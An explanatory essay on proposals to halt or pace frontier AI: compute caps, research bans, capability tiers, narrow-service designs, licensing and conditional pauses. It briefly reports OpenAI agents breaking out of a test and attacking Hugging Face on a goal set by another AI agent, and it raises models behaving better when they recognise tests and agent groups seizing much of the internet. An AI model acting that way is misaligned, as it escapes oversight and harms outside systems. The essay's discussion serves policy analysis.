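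The definition of AI is very broad, covering computer systems that perform tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions in physical, social or cyber domains". Scher and colleagues adapted it from an American bill to protect whistleblowers, and they admit it may be too broad, since it should exclude things like spellcheckers.

They keep it broad because "ASI is a moving target", meaning that the methods of building AI may change. If a treaty covered only machine learning, the approach behind today's models, researchers might look for a different approach and advance quickly without breaking the law. The phrase does not refer to changes in human ability, which complicate other definitions, because this treaty never measures AI against people. The treaty must still keep up with new technology, and a new approach that needed few AI chips would be much harder to police.

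### Models already above the cap

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computing power than the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The treaty would let people go on using these models. Anyone can download the weights of many of them, so a ban on their use would be unenforceable, and Scher and colleagues also want to preserve the benefits of current AI. "Halt" therefore means "train nothing larger than the cap". Oddly, the most capable models in the world could stay in service for years, but a company that lost its best model would commit a crime by training it again.

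Companies could still update old models with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training, a thousandth of what a 10²⁶ FLOP run uses. The aim is to allow small changes and prevent large ones. But Article IV limits each run rather than the total across runs, so a developer might try ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP. Each run would need approval, so inspectors could refuse, but a limit on the total would be simpler.

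Allowing people to use existing models works only if those models are safe enough. Barnett says it would stop working if someone built a "catastrophically dangerous" model, which includes any model that could substantially help build a dangerous successor. Inspectors would then have to watch how people used AI as well as how they trained it, even on small clusters. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously good enough at AI research to raise this problem. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing many of the company's shorter research tasks without help. This makes the 2025 judgment much less secure, though it doesn't prove that the models are dangerous in Barnett's sense. Negotiators who started from the draft today would have to ask again whether a limit on training is enough.

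### What better methods do to a fixed cap

A fixed cap becomes weaker as algorithmic efficiency improves, because developers can get more from the same number of operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at the cap does the work of

10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP

by today's methods. At 3 times a year, five years give a factor of 3⁵, or 243. The table shows the results for several rates.

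| Yearly improvement | What a 10²⁴ run matches after five years | Time until it matches a 10²⁶ run of today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 7.8 × 10³² | 1.1 years |

If training efficiency improved 3-fold a year, a developer who obeyed the cap could build the equivalent of one of 2026's largest models in a little over four years. If it improved 6-fold a year, the developer could by the fifth year build a model that would now take 78 times as much computing as a 10²⁶ run. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also argues that even a cap below the computing power developers commonly use would not pause AI.

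Nobody knows the true rate. Scher and colleagues use 3 times a year, from a 2024 study, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put their central estimate at 6, the top of that range, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 tests into one capability score, estimated how much the score rises when developers use more computing but keep the same methods, and credited the rest of the progress among leading models to better methods. Their estimate of the effect of computing came from only three families of models, all made by Meta. One family implied an improvement of about 4 times a year and another 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

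MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* produced the highest figure by tracking the least computing power that any model had needed to reach a given score. This method counts every shortcut, including training a small model on the answers of a large one, so it may exaggerate how fast the underlying science is moving. But the shortcuts matter for a treaty that leaves the large models running, because a developer could use those models to train a small, legal one unless the list of approved techniques ruled it out.

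Evidence suggests that the rate also depends on the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. When they removed individual improvements from small models and surveyed other studies, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, or at most 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help large runs more than small ones. If so, developers held to 10²⁴ FLOP would gain less than the table suggests. But the experiments used models far smaller than the cap would allow, so the slower rate probably doesn't fully apply.

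### Why the treaty restricts research

Regulators could keep lowering the cap as methods improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years to have the same effect, which is below the level at which the draft now requires any oversight. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually be dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

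So the draft also restricts research, which they call "normally a bad idea". Article VIII covers four kinds:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise its abilities or cut the computing it needs
- ways to spread training across many small sites, or otherwise evade the limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. Countries couldn't fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

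The closest precedent is probably the American law on nuclear secrets, under which some information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Scher acknowledges that this rule is controversial and that courts have never settled whether it is constitutional. Nuclear weapons research also took place mostly inside governments, while AI research is spread across companies and universities that are used to publishing.

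The time a research ban would gain depends on how many people obeyed it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making the research illegal would cut it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If it fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take 42 years instead of 4.2. Progress would probably slow by less, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas and use AI to do much of the work. The ban could still make a far larger difference than any plausible choice of starting cap.

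Since some progress would continue anyway, the draft lets officials change the thresholds. They would test models in the monitored range to see what a given amount of computing could now produce. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues value the joint approval requirement because it makes the limits hard to weaken. It also makes them hard to tighten, and an unchanged cap would become less restrictive if efficiency improved.

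### The same measure in existing law

Legislators already use training compute, but mostly to decide which developers must follow extra rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, though it can contest the presumption for its model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

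| Threshold | Law or proposal | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | Ban on training |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and reporting |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Sanders and Casar's bill, House version | Pause until a new department has staff and rules |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York laws | Duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents |
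| 10²⁶ FLOP | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Compulsory federal testing |

Developers trained DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well below both legal thresholds but about three times the treaty's cap. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap slightly below such models. They compare this to the naval treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the great powers had to scrap dozens of warships.

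A threshold that triggers duties can be fairly crude, because if the EU's is too low, some developers of harmless models run unnecessary tests. If the treaty's is too low, the world goes without harmless models for decades, and if it is too high, the treaty fails at its only purpose. Existing laws show that governments can write a compute threshold into law, but not that such a threshold is accurate enough for a ban.

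### How well computing power tracks danger

Critics object that computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do. Two models trained with equal computing can differ enormously in ability, but an inspector who counted only operations would treat them alike. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of large training runs in 2017, the leading older design needed about 77 times as much computing as the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, to perform equally well. Better data can have a similar effect, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress.

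Scher and colleagues largely concede the point. They would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it exists, whereas anyone can estimate how many operations a planned training run will take. Their list of approved techniques also helps, because it covers how developers choose and generate data as well as the algorithms. The cap is a rough measure with a large safety margin. This is a reasonable defence for someone who fears extinction and would gladly give up some harmless models, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the danger is small and sees the harmless models lost to that margin as the cap's main drawback.

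### Computation spent on using a model

A cap on training doesn't limit the computing power people use to run a model, which can matter as much. OpenAI got better results by letting o3 try each visual puzzle many times, and by running many agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. Neither method changes a model's weights, so neither counts as training under the treaty. Someone might also make an old model more capable without any training by finding a better way to instruct it.

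Barnett replies that if a model needs a great deal of computing to become dangerous in use, it will need a large cluster, which inspectors will already be watching. This only partly answers the concern, because the inspectors' main job would be to tell training from use and let the use continue. One method they might rely on, limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, makes large training runs impractical but hardly affects thousands of agents working separately. To catch dangerous use, inspectors would have to know what the agents were doing. The treaty could require that, but it would be more intrusive, and Scher and colleagues admit that monitoring use might prove impossible as AI improves. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed capping use directly, with a limit on how fast a system may compute as well as a limit on its training.

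### Which research to ban

The research ban has the same difficulty with definitions that the cap was meant to avoid. Article VIII bans work that advances general abilities and permits work on particular applications, but the transformer, the most important recent method, began as an application. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 to translate between languages, and they trained their best version on eight chips in three and a half days. The run took less than 10²⁰ FLOP, so the treaty would not have required approval for it. An official who read the paper in advance would have had to guess that a translation method would lead to chatbots.

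Scher leaves open exactly which research governments should ban. The draft treaty would give the decision to a division of its technical body, which would answer researchers' questions and update the rules, much as American officials do for nuclear secrets. The research limit would then depend partly on trust in this division, and companies would press it hard to approve their work.

The list of approved techniques may be a better safeguard than the definition. If a translation researcher discovered something as powerful as the transformer, no one could legally use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until officials added it to the list. This would hold even if officials hadn't recognized its importance. But the list wouldn't stop secret projects, which could use the method once the researcher published it.

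Secret research would be hard to detect. Scher cites a finding that developers made about half of the innovations in two leading models with less computing capacity than eight H100s, which is small enough to escape any known method of detection. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of computing to develop and test. Both findings can be true if most innovations are small and the few big ones show their full value only at scale. In that case, a cap on training would slow the most important research, even among people who ignored the research ban.

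Scher also finds it reassuring that so few people, perhaps tens of thousands, can advance AI, since inspectors could interview many of them. That advantage will disappear if AI takes over the research, because anyone can copy an AI researcher and hide it on a small cluster.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so it may be more practical to steer AI development than to restrict it. Barnett agrees that controls on computing would probably fail once a single home graphics chip could train a dangerous model. But he and his colleagues at MIRI want the controls to last only until people know how to build superintelligence safely, so they and the critics disagree mainly about whether a halt could last that long.

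## The view that narrow tools should be allowed and autonomous general systems forbidden

Some supporters of a halt would decide what to forbid by the kind of system, not the computing power used to build it. They would let AI surpass everyone at translating or predicting the shapes of proteins, but would forbid systems that combine such skill with breadth and the ability to act alone. They would allow a chess program that plays moves no grandmaster could foresee, for example, because it does nothing except play chess.

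### Aguirre's three properties

The fullest proposal of this kind comes from Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*. He rejects "human-level" as a test for the same reasons as the sceptics, that people differ too much and AI's abilities are uneven. In its place he puts three properties, which share their initials with AGI:

- autonomy, or how independently a system acts
- generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can do, including tasks nobody trained it for
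- intelligence, or how well it does them

Aguirre argues that only people have so far combined high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks one of these still needs people to act on its advice if it is passive, do the jobs it can't if it is narrow, or correct its mistakes if it is weak. A system with all three could replace people, and nobody could reliably predict what it would do. Aguirre doesn't claim that all other systems are safe. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and the forbidden combination to a pet tiger.

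His rules get stricter as a system gains these properties. The safety cases in the table are documented arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
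| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either of two computing caps | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only tier 4 is forbidden outright, and only until countries agree to lift the caps. Tier 3 systems "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure", according to Keep The Future Human, the essay's campaign website. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers can prove such things about short programs but not about today's leading models, so the rule currently comes close to banning tier 3.

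New regulators take years to set up, so he would begin with the courts. Developers of tier 3 systems would pay for any harm the systems did, even if the developers had been careful, and their executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable. He hopes most companies would do this.

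### What the caps would count

The caps start at 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. The total is a thousand times MIRI's cap and was larger than any training run known when Aguirre wrote. He can set the caps this high because they are only a backstop against superintelligence, and the tiers are supposed to deal with the rest.

By his estimates, OpenAI's o3 used perhaps 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each visual puzzle that a person can solve in 10 to 100 seconds. To match a person's speed, it would have needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is roughly the speed limit. For ordinary writing, GPT-4 could match the speed of human thought at only about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the limit would allow some 33,000 copies of it to work together. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would together have used less than a third of the limit if each had run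 at that rate.

The counting rules make the caps stricter than the numbers alone suggest. The total for an answer includes the training of the model that gave it, the training of any larger model whose answers it learned from, and the work of any other agents that contributed, so a developer could not get around the cap by using a huge model to train a small one. The count goes back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. A team of agents running at the speed limit without such human input would use up 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, and would then have to stop. This is a clever way to reward human involvement, although Aguirre's worked example applies the total only to training.

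### Five systems sorted

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Weak | Weak | Strong, at arithmetic | None, because it isn't AI |
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| Current chatbot that only answers | Disputable | Strong | Strong | 2 or 3 |
| Coding agent | Strong | Depends on the model inside | Strong | 2 or 3 |
| Team of research agents | Strong | Strong | Strong | 3, or 4 above a cap |

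Calculators fall outside Aguirre's classification only because he defines AI as software that learns from data or experience. A calculator would easily pass his test for intelligence, which is based on the tasks a system does best.

AlphaFold is the sort of system he wants to protect, since it outperforms every human at one useful task. But he would put an AI expert in virology in a higher tier, even if it were narrow and passive, because the subject is dangerous.

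Chatbots are harder to classify. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if people can "easily" make it carry out multi-step tasks with little oversight. He listed GPT-4 as not autonomous, but models have improved a great deal since, and many people now run chatbot models as agents. Read strictly, his definition puts the leading chatbots in tier 3 even when the version on sale only chats.

Most coding agents run on general models and can also do unrelated work, such as writing a tenancy agreement. A system counts as narrow only if its developers specifically designed and trained it for a limited range of tasks, so a general model with a coding interface wouldn't qualify.

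Research teams made up of AI models already exist. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system of general models that takes a project from the first idea to a finished paper without human help. One of its papers passed peer review at a 2025 conference workshop. That is better evidence of autonomy than of expertise, because workshops usually accept weaker papers than the main conference does. But Aguirre classed o3 as strong in intelligence, so a team built from the much better models of late 2026 would surely count as strong too.

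Three of the five systems could therefore be in tier 3, and companies already sell two of them. Aguirre wrote his rules to stop something he thought was a few years away. A government that adopted the rules now would have to exempt existing products, order them off the market or raise the threshold.

### Many services in place of one agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks nobody needs the autonomous general systems that this view would forbid. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. In a 2018 EA Global talk with the same title, he described a service as doing something that someone wants, in bounded time and with bounded resources.

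Translation is his main example. The system takes in text, produces a translation, and stops. It would benefit from extensive knowledge of chemistry, law and history, but not from plans about the future. Training it for both quality and efficiency would also train it not to use computation on anything that doesn't improve the translation. On this account, a system can have superhuman ability and nearly complete knowledge without being an agent.

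The collection of services as a whole would be general, because some services would build new ones. Drexler separates building services from using them. Self-driving cars are already developed this way. The company pools the experience its cars gather and trains a new version, which engineers test before sending it out, and the cars don't modify themselves on the road. This separation would help a regulator, who could examine a version knowing that it would stay the same.

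Drexler expects services to reach a superintelligent level, and he doesn't propose a halt. Some of these services would be agents with limited jobs, and he admits that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents". Services working together might begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and someone could deliberately use them to build a dangerous agent. A narrow tool such as a translator won't satisfy a person who wants software to go out and make as much money as possible, a case Drexler calls particularly difficult.

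### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would limit agency but allow generality, which Aguirre treats as one of the three sources of danger. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, describes agency as having the means to act, having goals, and being intelligent. It wants to limit the means and the goals and keep the intelligence.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety. The system would work in three steps:

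1. Software relabels the training data so that "someone claimed X" is distinct from "X is true". The model then learns to explain why people write what they write, instead of learning to write like them and perhaps picking up their drives.
2. The model learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given all the data. Training never rewards it for what happens after people act on an estimate, so it has nothing to gain by influencing them.
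3. Separate code, which people can read and audit, decides what to do with the estimates, and withholds an answer if the model judges the risk of releasing it too high.

The central result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous model:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all the models that training might start from are grouped by the size of their errors, R is the share of dangerous models in the group where that share is highest. C is the most that training could multiply that share. With made-up values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance of getting a dangerous model is at most one in a million.

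Nobody has measured R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a great harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, which random errors almost never produce. They argue that C is modest because training contains no signal that favours harm. Both arguments are plausible, but nearly all of the safety case depends on them, because the theorem does little more than multiply their conclusions. The relabelling step is also only a list of requirements so far, not a finished method.

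LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or the safety of larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor. The last omission matters most here because LawZero is now working on agentic versions. It also wants to use the predictor to oversee other companies' agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would still use the untrusted agent if its overseer has to be just as intelligent. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), a November study of guardrails built on other models, found that relying more on predicted consequences didn't consistently make agents safer and cost considerably more to run.

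### General models that do the narrow jobs

All three designs assume that people can have the benefits without the forbidden combination. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against this, since much of the work came from general models rather than programs built only to prove theorems. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* raises a similar objection to the services picture, which it takes to mean training a separate model from scratch for each task. Developers now train one large general model and adapt it to thousands of tasks.

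Drexler's later essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* cites the same trend as support. It argues that general models increasingly direct specialized agents, so being a generalist has itself become a specialized role. That seems right as a description of the industry, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because the system directing the agents would still be autonomous and general.

In *Engineering the future*, from *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre replies that some of the most capable systems for images, speech and scientific prediction are still fairly narrow, and that many designs lie between narrow and general. He expects people to lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI, but concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". That loss is probably greater now, because general agents have become much better at research since he wrote.

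### Turning a tool into an agent

A short program can turn a question-answering model into an agent, even though the model itself still only answers questions. The program sends the model a goal and prompts it for the first step. It runs the answer as a command, sends back the result and prompts for the next step, until the job is finished.

Aguirre acknowledges in a note that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system "that can't be easily turned autonomous". He suggests deliberately training models to plan badly or to avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the loop work less well, but would also make the model less useful to someone planning a clinical trial. The Scientist AI has the same problem, since Bengio and colleagues say that someone could use their predictor as part of an agent. They propose a guardrail in the surrounding code, but this doesn't protect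 against people who remove it.

Whether a capable general model is passive depends on who has it and what they connect it to. Aguirre seems to accept this, since he wants strict limits on publishing powerful models that anyone could modify.

Customers will also want the connection made. Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026) reported in January that businesses were reluctant to hand too much work to agents. Unreliability explains some of that reluctance. Aguirre points out that a 20-step job succeeds only about half the time if each step is 97 percent reliable. At 99.5 percent it succeeds nine times in ten, so a small improvement can make an agent worth paying for. By October, OpenAI's researchers were using agents heavily.

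Drexler expects competition to push people into handing fast tactical decisions to AI, but not strategic ones, where speed matters less and people can weigh the advice. That may be true for generals and chief executives, but it seems less likely to hold for the millions of ordinary office tasks where a firm saves money each time it removes a human approval. Aguirre proposes using liability to make autonomy expensive, which would at least counter that incentive if the courts can tell which systems are autonomous.

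### What an inspector could check

*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that regulators should examine a system's code, access permissions and connections to other software instead of trying to judge whether it "reasons" or "decides". For a chatbot, an inspector could establish from existing records whether an answer can set off an action before a person approves it, and whether the system holds passwords or can spend money. However, this inspection would cover only the product as its seller runs it, not what a buyer with a copy of the model might build at home.

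To catch that, testers would have to connect the model to the best available agent software and see how far it gets. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that a time horizon, the measure METR uses, tracks agency without requiring anyone to define a goal. A law could set the threshold for strong autonomy at, say, tasks that take a person a day. But a time horizon also rises when a model gets better at the work, so the test would measure some of what Aguirre calls intelligence as well as what he calls autonomy. Generality is easier to test, because an inspector can give a supposed coding tool a few dozen tasks unrelated to code.

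If a developer claimed to have built something like the Scientist AI, an inspector could check its training records for any reward that had depended on what happened after an answer. For AI services, Drexler lists features that people can examine even when a model's inner workings are obscure: how developers made it, how much computing power it has, which channels it can communicate through, and whether it can change. The channels may matter most when AI agents work as a team. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the goal of doing so came from another AI agent and not from any person, according to *Math for AI safety*, so an inspector who read only people's instructions would not have found it.

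## The view that developers should prove safety or slow down, with no fixed stopping point

Some people would ask developers for evidence about safety, rather than have lawmakers describe in advance which abilities, amounts of computing power or kinds of AI to forbid. In one version of this view, a company could release any system it had shown to be safe enough. In another, companies would slow down when tests revealed a danger, or when AI was improving faster than people could check it. Neither version sets a level of ability that AI may never pass.

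### Ball's case against defining superintelligence

Dean Ball and Max Tegmark continued their argument about the Statement on Superintelligence in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from late 2025. Ball, who had helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, called the concept "nebulous". A ban would require a legal definition, and he expected any plausible one to cover systems that people would want. As an example, he described a system that had largely solved mathematics, advanced some sciences by a century within a decade, sped up AI research, and outperformed everyone at coding and legal reasoning. Ball guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark feared.

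Ball thought that lawmakers would in practice ban the model after next. GPT-5 was then the current model, so they would allow GPT-6 and decide that GPT-7 was too frightening. After that, nobody could find out whether superintelligence was safe, because that requires building at least large parts of it and testing them in a confined setting. Governments would probably let one approved group do this work, and he thought that such a monopoly could be dangerous too.

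Ball's point about research was stronger a few years ago. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the models available then to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, safety researchers could now learn a great deal before anyone builds a stronger model, though they might still need one eventually, as Ball says.

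### Tegmark's licence

Tegmark replied that the law would be easy to write and needn't define superintelligence. He wants an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold in the United States. The law would list harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. If credible experts thought a system could cause one of these harms, its developer would have to show this was unlikely. Independent experts with no money at stake would weigh the evidence and either approve the system or tell the company to come back with a better case.

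His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would not stop the next drug, which might damage babies' kidneys, while a general duty to test for side effects covers both. In his version, thalidomide had already gone on sale in America. In fact, an FDA examiner had kept it off the market because the evidence of safety was inadequate, before anyone had connected it with birth defects, which supports his argument better than his own version does.

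Ball objected that regulators don't usually make companies prove a negative. He said the Federal Aviation Administration asks an aircraft maker for positive statements about the parts, such as that the turbine blades have a certain chemistry, rather than proof that a plane won't crash. Tegmark said that the government ultimately wants an overall figure, such as the average number of flight hours between failures, and that companies can achieve it however they like. He also cited nuclear power, where he said a builder must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years.

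Such a figure is much harder to produce for AI. If a system gets through n independent trials without a disaster, testers can be 95 percent confident that the chance of one is below about 3/n per trial. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean trials. A drug company can count side effects among thousands of patients, but nobody can stage 30,000 realistic opportunities for a model to overthrow the government, and a model that recognized the test might behave better than usual. Reactor engineers can't stage meltdowns either, but they can estimate the risk by combining the known failure rates of pumps and valves, which is close to what Ball meant by statements about parts. AI developers can't do the same because a model has no components with known failure rates.

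Much would therefore depend on the examiners' judgment. Ball put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent without something like an FDA for AI. Examiners who agreed with Ball and adopted a risk limit of one in 10,000, the same as his estimate, might approve almost anything. Examiners who agreed with Tegmark would refuse every powerful system until someone found a way to control it, so his licence would work as a ban.

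### What a regulator would do with a general technology

Ball also thought AI was too general for this kind of approval. An FDA examiner knows which disease a drug is meant to treat, but people use the same AI model for chemistry homework, contracts and payrolls. An AI regulator would need either very broad powers or a very narrow task, and Ball doubted that democratic politics would keep the task narrow. For example, industries threatened by AI would demand rules against job losses and use them to block useful technology.

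He illustrated this with two imaginary panels. He wouldn't worry about the Supreme Court voting on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he would expect all nine justices to say no. But a panel of union representatives and other interested parties, told to consider jobs and the economy, might block a model that was good for the country.

Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He proposed starting with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its system won't overthrow the US government. But the reasons he gave for people signing the Statement varied widely. Military figures feared losing control, some politicians feared that workers would depend on handouts, and religious leaders feared for human dignity. That supports Ball's prediction, since an agency with such varied backers would probably come under pressure to take up all their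 causes.

Even an honest agency can keep relying on outdated assumptions. Ball's example is the FDA, which judges drugs by average results across large groups of patients. This method suits a treatment that works the same way in everyone, but not one that doctors tailor to a single patient's cancer.

Ball's own approach relies more on the courts and on standards that develop from experience. He argued that companies that behave recklessly should pay for the damage, and that governments can control dangerous steps outside the model, for instance by making laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay "if we're all extinct". Ball conceded that liability doesn't work for the worst cases, because a pandemic might do $100 trillion of damage, which would bankrupt the company and leave its victims uncompensated.

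In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ball said he preferred something like bank supervision to drug approval, because AI products change constantly. Supervisors would examine how a company manages its risks instead of approving each product. He would select the companies by their research spending, which they already record carefully for tax purposes. Regulators could then decide whom to supervise without defining superintelligence, but supervisors would still need to know when to tell a company to stop.

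### Ball's imagined system and the AI of late 2026

By late 2026, AI had done much of what Ball expected it to do by 2030. It had solved several famous mathematics problems. The newsletter writer Alberto suggests in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Navier–Stokes solution is a sign that AI is advancing too quickly. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. AI was also far better than most people at coding, although its results were uneven. Legal reasoning is harder to judge because good lawyers often disagree about which argument is better.

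This supports Ball's warning about definitions. If Congress had passed a law in 2025 banning AI that was better than everyone at mathematics, it would have banned some of the most useful systems of 2026. The evidence gives less support to his expectation that such systems would be harmless. There was no catastrophe, but OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

Ball had also suspected that companies wouldn't release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. They have since shown some restraint, and Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models by the end of November. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so no decision about release could have prevented it. Tegmark's light requirement wouldn't cover testing either, because companies would only have to meet it before launch.

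### Pauses that depend on test results

A conditional pause takes effect only if tests give a certain result. Developers or regulators choose an ability that worries them, such as helping a novice make a dangerous virus, and decide which safeguards would make it tolerable. They then test each new model. If it has the ability and the safeguards aren't ready, work stops until they are. Nobody has to predict when this will happen, or how the model will compare with people at other tasks.

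In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) discusses companies' promises of this kind, which he calls if-then commitments. He admits that many were vague and came with little justification, but compares them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. That may be the fastest way to learn, but a company can also revise a commitment because it has become inconvenient, and outsiders may not be able to tell the difference.

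OpenAI came close to a conditional pause in 2026. It stopped training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and in September its largest planned training run was still on hold while it added new guardrails, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The hold was to end when the guardrails were ready rather than on a set date, but OpenAI alone would decide whether they were good enough.

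The US government has also held models back. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found that it had abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. The officials justified the delay by comparing one model with another, much as the 2023 pause letter did with GPT-4, so nobody had to define superintelligence.

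### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve too quickly for people to understand or control it. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this work.

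They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, people could therefore sign if they thought the world should prepare to intervene, even if they didn't think it was time to do so. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

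The letter needs no definition because it postpones the decision to slow down. The signatories might well disagree when the time came to decide. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, said that companies were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Someone who worried mainly about automated research might want to slow down before AI reached that level, while someone who worried about loss of control might wait for evidence that people were losing control.

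### Amodei's plan for pacing

In his September essay, Amodei called for slower progress but not a halt. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

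The essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei also suggested checkpoints, at which a model that reached a certain level of ability could advance only if its developer had evidence of particular safety properties, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Each checkpoint would be a conditional pause rather than a permanent stopping point, because a developer with good enough evidence could pass it.

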